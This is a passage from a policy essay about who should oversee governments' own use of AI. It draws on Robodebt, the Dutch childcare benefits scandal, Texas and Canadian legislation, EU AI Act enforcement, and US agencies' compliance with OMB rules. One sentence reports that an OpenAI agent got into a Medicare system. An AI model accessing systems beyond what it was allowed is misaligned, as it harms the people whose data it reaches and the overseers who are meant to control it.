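As in Australia, someone inside the government had warned of the problem. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in 2017 that the authority had wrongly treated parents who used the childcare agency and should compensate them. Her superiors ignored the advice.

### Whether an AI safety institute would have helped

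Both systems were simple compared with a frontier model. Robodebt did arithmetic that a clerk could do with a calculator. The Dutch model learned from data, but it produced only a risk score for each application. Knowing how to jailbreak a chatbot or measure its hacking skills would not have helped anyone examine either system.

An institute could still have checked a few hundred Robodebts against people's payslips and shown how many were wrong, but so could any competent auditor. Officials in both countries already had good reason to think that they were breaking the law, and they needed somebody who could order them to stop. Robodebt and the Dutch scandal are therefore strong evidence for binding rules on government, but weak evidence for having a frontier AI institute enforce them.

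A regulator of "AI" might not have had authority over Robodebt. The EU's AI Act isn't meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written by people, and OMB's definition of AI leaves them out too. Under such a definition, a ministry could escape the strict rules by replacing a good machine-learning model with a crude formula. A law about automated decisions would avoid this problem. Australia's government plans to have one but has been slow to produce it. The royal commission reported in July 2023 with 57 recommendations, and more than three years later the framework for automated decisions was still on the Attorney-General's list of priorities. By contrast, Albanese announced a regulator for frontier developers five months after an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare system.

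Welfare offices also differ from laboratories in ways that matter for a regulator. Just Security's *Government Use of AI is Expanding* argues that judging a tool's risks requires knowing the agency's workflow, its procedures and the people it deals with, and that outsiders find this hard to learn. A tester from UK AISI might not know that casual workers' incomes vary from week to week, or that a claimant who has moved house may never receive the letter asking her to explain a discrepancy. Likewise, in policing, a tester would need to know how officers actually use a facial recognition match.

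An institute could hire caseworkers, administrative lawyers and former police officers. But it would then be building a second organisation alongside its technical one, and the two would compete for money and the director's attention.

The institute's own skills will matter more as agencies start to use more capable models. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reported the royal commission's warning that future programmes with more complex AI could have "even more disastrous effects", partly because people would find them harder to understand. A frontier model might read a claimant's file, question her and write a fluent decision that cites a payslip she never sent. Lawyers who saw the decision could recognise the legal mistake, but they would need technical help to find out how often the model made it and whether the developer's next version would make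 it more often.

The two scandals also show that people can't always count on officials to refuse. Robodebt's calculations were automated, but officials designed the scheme and kept it going for years after lawyers had warned them. In the Netherlands, officials checked the applications that the model had scored highest, and the payments still stopped. But the officials who objected left memos, and the documents about Robodebt later helped its victims win more money. An AI system will leave a similar record only if somebody designs it to keep one and makes sure that its users can't delete it.

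### Starting by order and by purchase

The practical reason to begin with government is speed. A president or prime minister can order departments to test their AI immediately, while a law regulating companies may take years. In a sense, the United States has already followed this sequence. The Office of Management and Budget first set minimum practices for agencies' riskiest AI in March 2024, almost two years before California's law on frontier developers came into force. Constitutional duties such as due process already applied to agencies.

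Governments can also influence companies by being demanding customers. British public bodies have about 1,500 AI contracts worth a reported £3.35 billion, according to Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI*. If they all required proof of a system's error rates, suppliers would have to learn to measure them, and could offer the same proof to banks and hospitals at little extra cost. In an earlier case from the car industry, the US government ordered about 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver's-side airbags in the mid-1980s, when hardly any American cars had them. Ford had to work out how to build them, and later sold cars with airbags to the public. Congress did not make airbags mandatory in new cars until the 1990s.

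However, a government can also use its buying power for other purposes. In August 2026 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and its allies urged GSA to remove "unbiased AI" requirements from federal contracts, according to EPIC's *Government AI Use*. Groups like these also want stricter rules for government AI. The same contract can include a rule about error rates and a rule about a chatbot's political opinions, and a supplier has to accept both or lose the sale.

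### The Texas act

Texas has partly adopted this approach in law. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative, originally proposed a broad law that would have made companies assess and manage the risks of "high-risk" AI, but legislators dropped most of those duties. Governor Greg Abbott signed the final Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act in June 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

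Several of its rules apply only to public bodies. An agency has to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, even if this is obvious. It may not give people "social scores" that lead to unjustified bad treatment. It may not use AI to identify particular people from biometric data, or from images gathered online, without their consent if this would infringe their legal rights. Hospital districts and public universities don't count as public bodies under these rules.

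But the act also covers companies. It bans anyone from developing or deploying AI in Texas with the intention of encouraging suicide or crime, or of discriminating unlawfully. Intention is hard to prove, and the act specifies that a system's unequal effects on different groups are not enough to prove it. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and he has to give an offender 60 days to fix the problem before suing. The fine for a violation that can't be fixed is up to $200,000. A new state AI council can advise and train public bodies, but it can't make binding rules.

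The act would do very little in the benefits case. The ministry wouldn't have to disclose the fraud model because claimants never interact with it, and the ministry didn't intend to discriminate against anybody. Senate Bill 1964, a lesser-known law from the same year, is more relevant because it makes Texas agencies list their AI systems and meet minimum standards for those that control important decisions about people. The state's technology department sets the standards, rather than a body that tests frontier models.

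### Whether rules would leave the state too weak

The most serious objection to regulating the government's own use first is that it could leave the state unable to keep up with the companies it is supposed to oversee. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, another Forethought publication, Vaintrob (2025) argues that the US government is already behind and that the gap will probably widen. Companies that use AI well gain money and experience that help them use it even better. Officials without good tools may not understand what these companies are doing and may come to rely on them to explain it. A government that has avoided AI for years may also respond to a crisis by rushing to adopt a lot of it without testing it.

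Vaintrob notes that private job advertisements are four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and that the Defense Department accounts for 70 to 90% of federal AI contracts. The job figures are rather weak evidence, since the private sector includes the companies that build AI. Agencies have also adopted more AI since she wrote. The number that reported AI uses rose from 21 in 2023 to 41 in 2025, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. But an agency can report a use without benefiting much from it, and companies have been adopting more AI too.

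Safeguards don't seem to be the main thing holding agencies back. Vaintrob lists burdensome legal requirements, but also scarce technical staff, poor funding, old computer systems, convoluted purchasing and no reward for officials who try something new. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, Mahmood (2026), who wants much faster adoption, blames pay caps, slow hiring, rules that make new officials sell their investments, and dysfunctional procurement. These problems would remain even if the government dropped every safeguard in M-25-21.

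Clear rules can even speed up the government's adoption of AI, as Vaintrob accepts. A cautious official who doesn't know what is allowed will probably avoid using AI, because she will get the blame if a new tool goes wrong and little credit if it works. If the rules let her use AI to summarise public comments but require her to test any tool that decides claims, she can start using it for the comments right away.

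Badly drafted rules, however, can do harm. Stanford RegLab (2024) warned OMB against treating software that digitises documents like software that makes decisions about people. Its extreme example was the Postal Service having to let individuals opt out of AI. Delay also hurts the people the rules are meant to protect. If software that reads scanned forms saves two weeks on each of 100,000 claims a year, holding it up for six months makes claimants wait a combined 100,000 weeks longer. Vaintrob adds that agencies will drop safeguards that are too much work, especially in a crisis.

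The rules should probably be strict for a few government uses of AI and relaxed for the rest. Mackenzie-Gray Scott sorts public tasks by how much they vary from case to case and by whether a mistake could interfere with someone's human rights. Digitising a form is routine, and an official can correct a misread date before it affects anyone. Stopping a payment can leave a family without food, so the strict rules should apply even if the calculation is routine.

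Most of the AI that a government needs to keep up with developers would fall under the more relaxed rules. A regulator that uses a model to read a company's safety documents or search its code for weaknesses isn't deciding whether anybody gets a benefit or goes to jail. Strict rules for the fraud model would hardly slow that work.

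## The view that a body outside the executive should oversee government use

Binding rules on the government's own use of AI need someone to enforce them, and some people argue that an AI safety institute inside a ministry can't do it. The institute's director answers to a minister, who sits in Cabinet with the ministers whose departments the institute would inspect. That minister is often also responsible for getting the country to use more AI. If the institute announced that the welfare ministry's fraud-detection model was illegal, it would embarrass its own minister both as a member of the government and as a promoter of AI.

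Support for this view extends beyond campaigners. McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada's New Privacy Regulator* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, defends a plan to bring the regulator of private companies closer to ministers, but it treats independence as "essential" for a regulator that investigates federal institutions.

Governments have in the past separated promoting a technology from regulating it. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until 1974, when Congress abolished the commission and gave its regulatory role to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

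### What independence consists of

A regulator's independence depends on who can appoint and dismiss its head, who funds it, whom it reports to, and whether it can publish findings and impose penalties without a minister's consent. A weakness in one of these can undermine the others. For example, a commissioner with a seven-year term can still lose half her staff if the ministry she criticised sets her budget, and a secure budget does little to help her if a minister decides which of her reports are published.

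CAISI has none of these protections. The White House removed its director after four days, and officials told it to pause its public reports. Three bodies that already oversee governments are much better protected:

| | Privacy Commissioner of Canada | European Data Protection Supervisor | US Government Accountability Office (GAO) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints the head? | Cabinet, with the approval of both houses of Parliament, for seven years | The European Parliament and the member states' governments, for five years | The president, with the Senate's consent, for 15 years |
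| Who can dismiss the head? | Cabinet, if both houses ask it to | The EU's Court of Justice | Congress |
| Who sets the budget? | Parliament, on the government's proposal | The European Parliament and the member states' governments | Congress |
| Who receives its reports? | Parliament | The European Parliament, the governments and the European Commission | Congress |
| Can it publish without a minister's consent? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
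| Can it fine a public body? | No | Yes | No |

### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Canada came close to creating an AI regulator that failed almost all of these tests. In June 2022 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, introduced Bill C-27, which included an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. According to *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022), anyone responsible for a "high-impact" AI system would have had to assess and reduce the risk of harm or biased results. The minister could have ordered a company to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. A company that ignored its duties could have been fined up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher.

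The act would not have applied to federal government institutions or to anything under the control of the defence minister or the heads of the two main intelligence agencies. The government could also have exempted other federal or provincial departments by regulation. In the benefits case, a bank using the fraud model to screen customers would have had to check it for bias, but a federal welfare ministry using the same model would not.

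Charland and colleagues describe the act as a regulation of international and interprovincial trade, which may partly explain the gap. But the Canadian Parliament doesn't need its trade power to make rules for federal departments. Departments already had some rules under a Treasury Board directive that took effect in 2019, which requires them to assess automated decision systems before using them and to publish the results. But the Treasury Board is a committee of Cabinet ministers, so the government was still overseeing its own use.

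The exclusion drew complaints from the start. In a November 2022 debate, a member of Parliament said the government was holding companies accountable while giving itself "the ultimate loophole" (openparliament.ca, 2022). The Assembly of First Nations, which represents First Nations across Canada, called the exemption for defence and intelligence "chilling", according to the campaign group OpenMedia.

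The planned regulator was not independent either. The minister could have appointed a senior official as AI and Data Commissioner, but he didn't have to. He could have delegated to the commissioner any of his powers under the main part of the act, except the power to make regulations. The commissioner would have had no fixed term, and the minister could have taken back any of those powers. The minister was also responsible for helping Canada's AI industry grow.

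Witnesses before the House of Commons industry committee repeatedly criticized this arrangement. One said in December 2023 that a department that both promoted and regulated AI could not be trusted, and compared it to nuclear agencies with the same two roles (House of Commons of Canada, 2023). Sam Andrey wanted Parliament to appoint the commissioner because the minister would have "competing roles" (openparliament.ca). Two lawyers, David Young and Alexander Jarvie, also wanted the commissioner to be independent of the ministry, and Young also supported appointment by Parliament (openparliament.ca).

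Christelle Tessono would have let Cabinet appoint the commissioner, according to openparliament.ca, but wanted the office to have its own power to audit companies without waiting for a complaint, penalise them and take unlawful AI systems off the market. Such a commissioner would have been less independent of the government than an officer of Parliament, but might have worked better than one who could only write reports. The minister had by then proposed amendments giving the commissioner powers to investigate, but Tessono thought they fell far short.

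Most of these witnesses were worried that the minister would go easy on companies. Since the act excluded federal institutions, even a fully independent commissioner could not have inspected a welfare ministry. Their testimony is good evidence that people distrust a regulator that works for a promoter of AI, but weaker evidence about who should oversee the state. A legislature that wants to oversee government use has to apply the law to the government as well as make the regulator independent of it.

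The committee was still working on the bill in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had the parliamentary session ended, which killed all unfinished government bills. Canada had opened its own AI safety institute in November 2024, inside the same industry department. The government's new privacy bill, C-36, introduced in June 2026, covers some automated decisions but does not bring back the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Bill C-36 (Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act) introduced*.

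### How the European Union divides the work

The EU's AI Act covers public bodies as well as companies, except when they use AI exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models, but other regulators supervise public bodies that use AI.

Under Articles 70 and 74 of the EU's AI Act, the European Data Protection Supervisor regulates the use of AI by the EU's own institutions. Article 100 lets the Supervisor fine an institution up to €1.5 million for a banned use of AI, such as some kinds of social scoring, and up to €750,000 for other violations. Companies face much larger fines under Article 99, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for a banned use. The bans took effect in February 2025, and the Supervisor's power to fine took effect in August 2025.

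The Supervisor has shown some willingness to confront the Commission under older data protection rules. In March 2024 it found that the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 had broken those rules, and it ordered the Commission to stop some transfers of data outside Europe. The Commission changed its arrangements with Microsoft, and the Supervisor closed the case in July 2025. An institute that reported to the Commission's technology department would have found it much harder to give that order.

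But an independent appointment can go wrong too. In January 2025 the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed different candidates for Supervisor. Parliament backed a Commission official, who would have supervised his former employer. The previous Supervisor stayed in office after his term ended.

Under the EU AI Act, national authorities oversee public bodies' use of AI in each member state. For AI in policing, migration and the courts, Article 74 requires a country to choose its data protection authority or another body that meets the same standards of independence. AI used for welfare benefits is not on that list, so a country can assign it to a different regulator, though Article 70 still requires that regulator to act independently and without bias.

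Article 99 also lets each member state decide how far its regulators can fine public bodies. Countries have used a similar clause in data protection law very differently. Germany rules out fines on public authorities in most cases, Ireland caps them at €1 million, and the Netherlands allows the same maximum as for companies. If countries differ as much under the AI Act, welfare ministries in two member states could make the same mistake with the same model and only one would be fined.

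How this works for benefits won't be clear for some time, because the Commission has proposed postponing the high-risk rules that cover them to as late as December 2027. Under Article 111, high-risk systems that public authorities are already using when the rules start have until August 2030 to comply.

### The Dutch data protection authority

The Dutch authority has already fined a government department over an algorithm. In December 2021 it announced a €2.75 million fine on the tax administration for its conduct in the childcare benefits scandal. The tax administration had kept dual-nationality records on about 1.4 million people after it no longer needed them. It had also used nationality to score applications for risk and to look for organised fraud. In April 2022 the authority fined it another €3.7 million over a secret list of more than 270,000 suspected fraudsters, some of whom had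 done nothing wrong.

The authority did this without being fully independent. The government appoints its chair on a minister's nomination, and its funding comes through the justice ministry. But it seems to have had enough protection: the chair has a fixed term, European law forbids ministers to give the authority instructions, and the authority can impose fines by itself.

The authority was also able to act under data protection law, without an AI law. Data protection law applies to a crude formula like Robodebt's as much as to AI, but it mainly governs how an organisation handles personal information. A model can comply with it and still be bad at finding fraud. The fines also came long after the harm. The tax administration had stopped using nationality in the model in 2018, three years before the first fine.

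In January 2023 the authority opened a unit to coordinate oversight of algorithms. The unit collects signs of trouble from across the economy and government, publishes regular reports on the risks, and helps the country's regulators interpret the rules consistently. Enforcement stayed with the authority and the other regulators. In November 2024 the authority and the Dutch inspectorate for digital infrastructure advised the government to put the authority in charge of overseeing most high-risk uses under the AI Act.

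The government planned to give the unit €1 million in its first year, rising to €3.6 million by 2026, roughly a twentieth of UK AISI's budget. That might pay for a good team to examine fraud models, but not for one that could test a frontier model as UK AISI does.

### Designs for the United States

American reformers have a wide choice of models for an oversight body. *AI in Criminal Justice* (Astrachan, Kharel and colleagues, 2026), a report by a Stanford law school class, compared four kinds that might guide the use of AI by police, prosecutors and courts. It judged them on ease of setup, expertise, openness, stability, influence and speed of response to new problems, and found that none did well on all six.

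Advisory committees are the easiest bodies to create, but they are also among the easiest to end. The National Commission on Forensic Science persuaded the Justice Department to adopt several reforms, including telling laboratories to stop testifying to "reasonable scientific certainty". The commission lasted four years before a new administration let it lapse. Congressional subcommittees are also quick to set up and can draft laws, but the next Congress can dissolve them.

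Agencies that work for Congress can build more expertise. The Office of Technology Assessment produced nearly 750 reports between 1972 and 1995, when Congress stopped funding it. Each report took 18 to 24 months, long enough today for several generations of AI models to be released. The Government Accountability Office has operated for more than a century. Federal agencies have to respond to its recommendations, and they carried out about 75% to 77% of them from 2019 to 2023 and 70% in 2024.

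The students thought that sentencing commissions came closest to a good balance. The federal commission has seven members, at most four from the same party, and up to 100 staff who study how judges sentence people. It updates its guidelines every year. But it belongs to the judicial branch, because Congress saw sentencing as a job for judges. Astrachan and colleagues doubt that anyone could put an AI regulator there.

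They conclude that a body can have a lot of influence without binding powers. Their best example is an FBI advisory board, which reported that the bureau had adopted 96% of its recommendations. But police forces that break the resulting standards face a serious penalty, since they can lose access to FBI databases. The board is also part of the executive branch, and almost all its members come from law enforcement. GAO's record is more relevant, but in 2025 OMB failed to answer GAO's ordinary requests for information about frozen federal funds, and some Republicans proposed cutting GAO's budget by nearly half. The cut failed, but agencies are least willing to cooperate in the disputes where an overseer without binding powers most needs them to.

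The class finished its report three months before the Supreme Court made an independent regulator much harder to create. In June 2026 the Court overturned a 91-year-old precedent and upheld President Trump's firing of a Federal Trade Commission member without cause (Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026)). In another case it did not let him fire a Federal Reserve official, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. But Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* explains that Congress can no longer protect the heads of multi-member agencies that exercise executive power from being fired at will. The president could therefore fire members of the bipartisan commission that ControlAI wants for AI developers at will.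 He could do the same to members of a similar commission for government use, who would be inspecting his own departments.

This ruling doesn't apply to GAO, which belongs to Congress, but Congress can't easily give GAO the power to punish. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not give executive power to GAO's head, because Congress can remove that official. An American body that doesn't answer to the president can therefore investigate and publish, but it will usually have to rely on the courts to order agencies to stop using a model.

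Congress could still pay GAO to test the models that agencies use in benefits decisions, require agencies to give GAO the data, and have the error rates published. A claimant's lawyer could then use those rates in court. Most of GAO's people are generalists, so it would need better technical staff, whom it could borrow from CAISI.

### One regulator or two

A country that has decided to regulate both companies and public bodies could give both jobs to one independent regulator. Canada's Privacy Commissioner has done both for years, and a case from 2021 shows the advantage of being able to investigate both the seller and the government user of the same system. Clearview AI had gathered billions of photos from the internet without consent and sold a face-searching service to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national police force. The Commissioner and three provincial counterparts found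 that the company had carried out unlawful mass surveillance. Four months later he found that the police had broken the law by using the service. The police had at first wrongly told his office that they didn't use it. They rejected his finding but agreed to carry out his recommendations.

His investigators presumably had to learn how the software worked only once. With two regulators, the police and the company might have blamed each other, and each regulator might have waited for the other to act. The same could easily happen in the benefits case. If the company blamed the ministry's old income records and the ministry blamed the company's training data, someone would have to examine both.

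Canada's government now wants to split oversight between two bodies. Under House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026), the Privacy Commissioner would continue to oversee federal institutions, while a new commission would take over the oversight of private companies. The commission could fine companies, which the Commissioner can't do. The bill was still at second reading in the House of Commons in August, according to Parliament of Canada. In *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, Rijo (2026) expected the autumn session to decide whether it passes.

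Geist (2026), in *Canada's Digital Super-Regulator*, is scathing about the plan. Cabinet would appoint all five commissioners, who would also police harmful content on social media, and most of them would work mainly on that. He points out that Britain and Australia give privacy and online safety to separate regulators. In both countries one privacy regulator covers public bodies and companies, whereas Canada would divide privacy cases between regulators according to whether a public body or a company had broken the rules.

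McCarthy Tétrault sees more merit in the split. A regulator that investigates the government has to be independent of it, but a regulator of companies can reasonably consider trade, competition and innovation, in which ministers have a legitimate interest. Under the bill, the new privacy official would have no fixed term, and the minister could direct some of that official's work. This might be tolerable when the official regulates private companies, but it would be unacceptable if the official also oversaw the minister's own department.

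Conflicts of interest are a strong reason for having two regulators. If a regulator had approved the fraud model before the company sold it, and the model then went wrong, the regulator would be tempted to blame the ministry rather than admit its own mistake. It would also depend on the government for money while inspecting government departments, so it might find private companies safer to pursue. Even regulators outside ministries can have competing duties. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has questioned Britain's equality, data protection and communications regulators about how they balance safety with a new duty to consider economic growth.

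A public body also needs legal authority for what it does, while a company can generally do anything the law doesn't forbid. Even if the Robodebt computer program had been perfectly accurate, officials would have had no right to raise debts by averaging people's incomes. An inspector of welfare ministries therefore needs lawyers who know benefits law, but an inspector of frontier developers could do without them.

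The two jobs overlap most in testing, and regulators can share testers while reporting to different authorities. Article 75 of the EU's AI Act allows for something like this. If a national authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it can't get information about the general-purpose model the system is built on, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply the relevant information within 30 days. The national authority still decides whether a public body using the system broke the law.

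An AI safety institute could test government models for an independent regulator, even if the institute stayed inside a ministry. The regulator would choose which department to inspect, ask the institute to test that department's model, and publish the results. The regulator would need a legal right to the institute's help, because otherwise a minister could protect a colleague by claiming the institute was too busy. In Britain, Parliament could give that right to the data protection regulator, which already covers both departments and companies. Parliament would also have to widen the regulator's remit beyond personal data if it wanted the regulator to check how well a ministry's model worked.

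## Whether one part of government can discipline another

A regulator with a legal right to inspect a ministry still has to get the ministry to change. The ministry might delay, decide that the rules don't cover its fraud model, or persuade Parliament to exempt it. The American political scientist James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal described this problem in the 1977 essay *Can the government regulate itself?* They thought that even an efficient agency can fail when its job is to change how another agency behaves, and that this less familiar problem might matter more than the red tape and inefficiency that critics of bureaucracy mostly complained about.

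They were pessimistic, because a public agency has allies in the legislature, the courts and interest groups, and can often get an exemption easily. This happened soon afterwards with the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company. It was building the Tellico Dam, which threatened a small protected fish called the snail darter. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that the Endangered Species Act forbade the authority to finish the dam. Congress exempted the dam the next year, and the authority finished it.

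Wilson and Rachal concluded that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible", and that people who want more regulation may have to leave the daily work to private organizations. On this view, a country that wanted strict rules for fraud models might do best to hire a company to run them. But a ministry would usually still decide whether to stop a payment, so the regulator would have to oversee the ministry too.

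### Why an agency might break a rule that a company obeys

In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro turned this pessimism into a testable theory. They assume that companies and agencies both obey a rule if obeying costs less than breaking it. The equipment, staff and tests cost the same for both. But a company can usually pass the expense on to its customers, whereas an agency's managers have to ask politicians for a bigger budget, higher charges or cuts to something else. An agency also risks less by breaking the rule, because a regulator is less likely to punish it, its appeals are more likely to succeed, and it has less business to lose if people hear about the violation.

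Suppose a bank and a welfare ministry use the same fraud model, and a new rule requires both to test it every year and have someone read each flagged file.

| | Bank | Ministry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing and extra staff | $1 million | $1 million |
| Difficulty of raising the money | $0.1 million | $0.6 million |
| **Total cost of obeying** | **$1.1 million** | **$1.6 million** |
| Fine of $2 million, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it | 60%, or $1.2 million | 40%, or $0.8 million |
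| Lost business or reputation | $0.3 million | $0.1 million |
| **Total expected cost of breaking the rule** | **$1.5 million** | **$0.9 million** |

The bank saves $400,000 by obeying the rule, and the ministry saves $700,000 by breaking it. A fine of just over $1.33 million would make the bank obey, but the ministry's fine would have to exceed $3.75 million. Alternatively, the regulator could keep the fine at $2 million and raise the ministry's chance of having to pay it from 40% to more than 75%.

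Paying for the tests would probably be easier. If the legislature gave the ministry $1 million for testing and staff, its managers wouldn't have to fight for the money, and complying would cost them almost nothing. Konisky and Teodoro list such subsidies as a possible reform, along with tougher enforcement and privatisation. The expense is a problem for American agencies. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that an IT official at the Agriculture Department called it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop after staff cuts. A bank in that position could hire more people and charge its customers slightly more.

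A violation does the same harm whether an agency or a company commits it, but a regulator may find the agency harder to punish. The regulator may rely on the agency's services, its own staff may think of the agency's managers as fellow public servants, and the agency may well get the penalty overturned. A regulator that cares about results might therefore sensibly spend its time on companies.

The theory leaves out officials who follow rules because they think they should. It also assumes that the regulator knows about every violation. That is a big assumption for AI, because agencies write their own inventories of AI uses and mostly judge their own compliance.

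### Power plants, hospitals and water utilities

Konisky and Teodoro tested their theory on two American laws, the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act, because both cover public and private bodies that do much the same work. They used government records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and on all 4,277 water utilities that served at least 10,000 people from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the utilities.

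They used regressions to compare public and private facilities that were otherwise alike. They adjusted for each facility's size, its earlier violations and penalties, differences between states and years, and the income, poverty, unemployment and racial make-up of the surrounding county. They also adjusted for type and earlier inspections for the power plants and hospitals, and for age and water source for the utilities. For penalties, they compared only facilities that had broken the rules that year.

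| | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any clean air violation in a year | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| A high-priority clean air violation | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations by a water utility | 0.02 more a year, or 14% of the average | Yes |
| Monitoring violations by a water utility | 0.18 more a year, or 29% of the average | Yes |
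| Any punishment for a clean air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
| A fine for a clean air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action for a drinking water violation | About 3% less likely | No |

These percentages understate the gaps between public and private water utilities. Konisky and Teodoro calculated them for a typical utility in Colorado, which would have few violations, and then compared the result with the much higher average for all utilities. Their regression coefficients imply that a public utility has about 60% more health violations and about 70% more monitoring violations than a private one with the same characteristics.

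The monitoring violations are probably the best guide to how agencies will treat AI rules. A utility can break a health limit because its river is dirty, which isn't always the manager's fault, but it commits a monitoring violation when its staff take too few samples, analyse them badly or report problems late. Most of OMB's minimum practices for high-impact AI also involve testing, monitoring and keeping people informed.

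The evidence about penalties is weaker. Regulators punished public power plants and hospitals about as often as private ones but fined the public ones less. Konisky and Teodoro argue that the water result still counts because their data cover almost every utility of that size. But a gap can arise by chance even in complete data, and if ownership made no difference, a gap at least this large would have an 18% probability. When they widened the clean air analysis to every kind of large facility, the gap in violations was no longer statistically significant either, perhaps because the facilities differed so much.

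These results are also hard to apply to a ministry. More than nine in ten of the public bodies in the study belonged to local governments, although most of the public hospitals belonged to states or the federal government. A federal or state regulator and a town's water utility answer to different bosses. When the regulator and the agency are in the same executive, the president or prime minister might narrow the gap by ordering the agency to obey, or widen it by telling the regulator to leave the agency alone. Federal facilities in the study also tended to break the rules more often than private ones, but the study included only 137 federal facilities.

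Konisky and Teodoro also didn't measure the political costs in their theory. Public utilities and hospitals may break more rules partly because they serve places that companies avoid. None of the facilities was under any rule about AI. There is no agreed limit on how many honest claimants a fraud model may flag, comparable to the legal limit for lead in drinking water.

### What American agencies did about the April 2026 deadline

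Federal agencies had until April 3, 2026, to follow OMB's minimum practices for high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

Some agencies did the required work. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in all the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses, such as AI that helps doctors review colonoscopies, and retired or pulled back four others. The Labor Department said it had paused or stopped every use that didn't meet the requirements, and listed only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents. NASA said its single high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed that nobody had finished the independent review and that staff were still working out how to monitor the system. The State Department retired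 one tool and gave no information about how people could appeal the results of the other two.

Other agencies reclassified AI systems as no longer high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency, which enforces the two laws that Konisky and Teodoro studied, did this with an AI records system. The agency hadn't met all the requirements for its one remaining high-impact use. The Energy Department reclassified two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. These decisions may well have been right, since a general office assistant isn't normally used to decide anyone's rights. But reclassifying a system is also an easy way to avoid the requirements, and it spares an agency the yearly paperwork of a waiver. The only waiver FedScoop described was for an Energy Department search tool that wasn't high-impact anyway.

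Five other departments (Commerce, Justice, Transportation, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services) didn't answer FedScoop and hadn't posted updated inventories. Commerce, CAISI's parent department, may have updated its inventory without publishing it, but it would be awkward for CAISI to inspect other departments while its own couldn't show that it had met the deadline.

Some agencies had also missed an earlier deadline of September 30, 2025, for publishing compliance plans. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) reported that nine of about two dozen large agencies had published neither a plan nor the AI strategy that was also due. NASA and the Justice Department mentioned the government shutdown, which started the day after the deadline.

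The agencies with the most power over people seem to have been among the slowest to comply. Before the April deadline, the FBI hadn't completed the required impact assessments for its nine high-impact uses of AI, which included facial recognition, according to FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. FedScoop found in the inventory that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents were using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs, before the agency had finished the app's impact assessment. Homeland Security, which includes ICE, posted its inventory update in mid-July, more than three months late. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology gave the department some credit for revising the inventory at all, but told FedScoop that the changes were "puzzling and uneven".

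Reviewers have reached different conclusions about how bad Homeland Security's record is. In February 2026, GAO found that the department's January inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). But the department's own inspector general found that it hadn't done enough to show that its AI followed the rules, as the legal publication Lawfare reported. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argued in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that the department and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal standards. These findings can all be true, because an agency can complete an inventory without revealing how often its software identifies the wrong person.

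A recent ICE contract shows how an agency can be left to enforce AI rules on itself. In September, ICE awarded $125 million to a Thomson Reuters subsidiary for services that would let ICE monitor a million people and identify possible crime and fraud before it happened. Homeland Security's AI directive prohibits improper large-scale monitoring and improper predictions of people's future behaviour. An ICE spokesperson told Wilkinson that if the contractor used AI, ICE's own IT office would assess whether that complied with the directive.

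Inspectors general are a partial answer to this problem, because they work inside agencies but can publish criticism of them. The Small Business Administration told OMB that it had no high-impact AI. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that in September the agency's inspector general called for better classification of high-impact uses and an AI governance board. GAO and Congress had already criticised the agency's handling of AI, so the inspector general's advice may not change much by itself.

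The evidence for Wilson and Rachal's claim is mixed. OMB cannot fine agencies, yet at least three departments retired, paused or pulled back systems around the deadline. No comparable group of companies faced the same deadline, so the results can't show that agencies obey AI rules less than companies do. Companies also had a patchy record of keeping their voluntary promises to the Biden White House. But the agencies had two years to prepare, and the late ones included those that can arrest and deport people.

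### OMB under review

GAO oversees OMB, which in turn oversees the agencies. In March 2026 GAO reported on whether OMB's guidance helps agencies protect people's privacy when they use AI. GAO asked 12 experts to identify the main difficulties and picked ten that OMB could reasonably address. OMB had fully dealt with two, staff skills and how to introduce privacy protections quickly and widely. It hadn't fully dealt with the other eight, and its guidance didn't specify which privacy risks agencies should consider.

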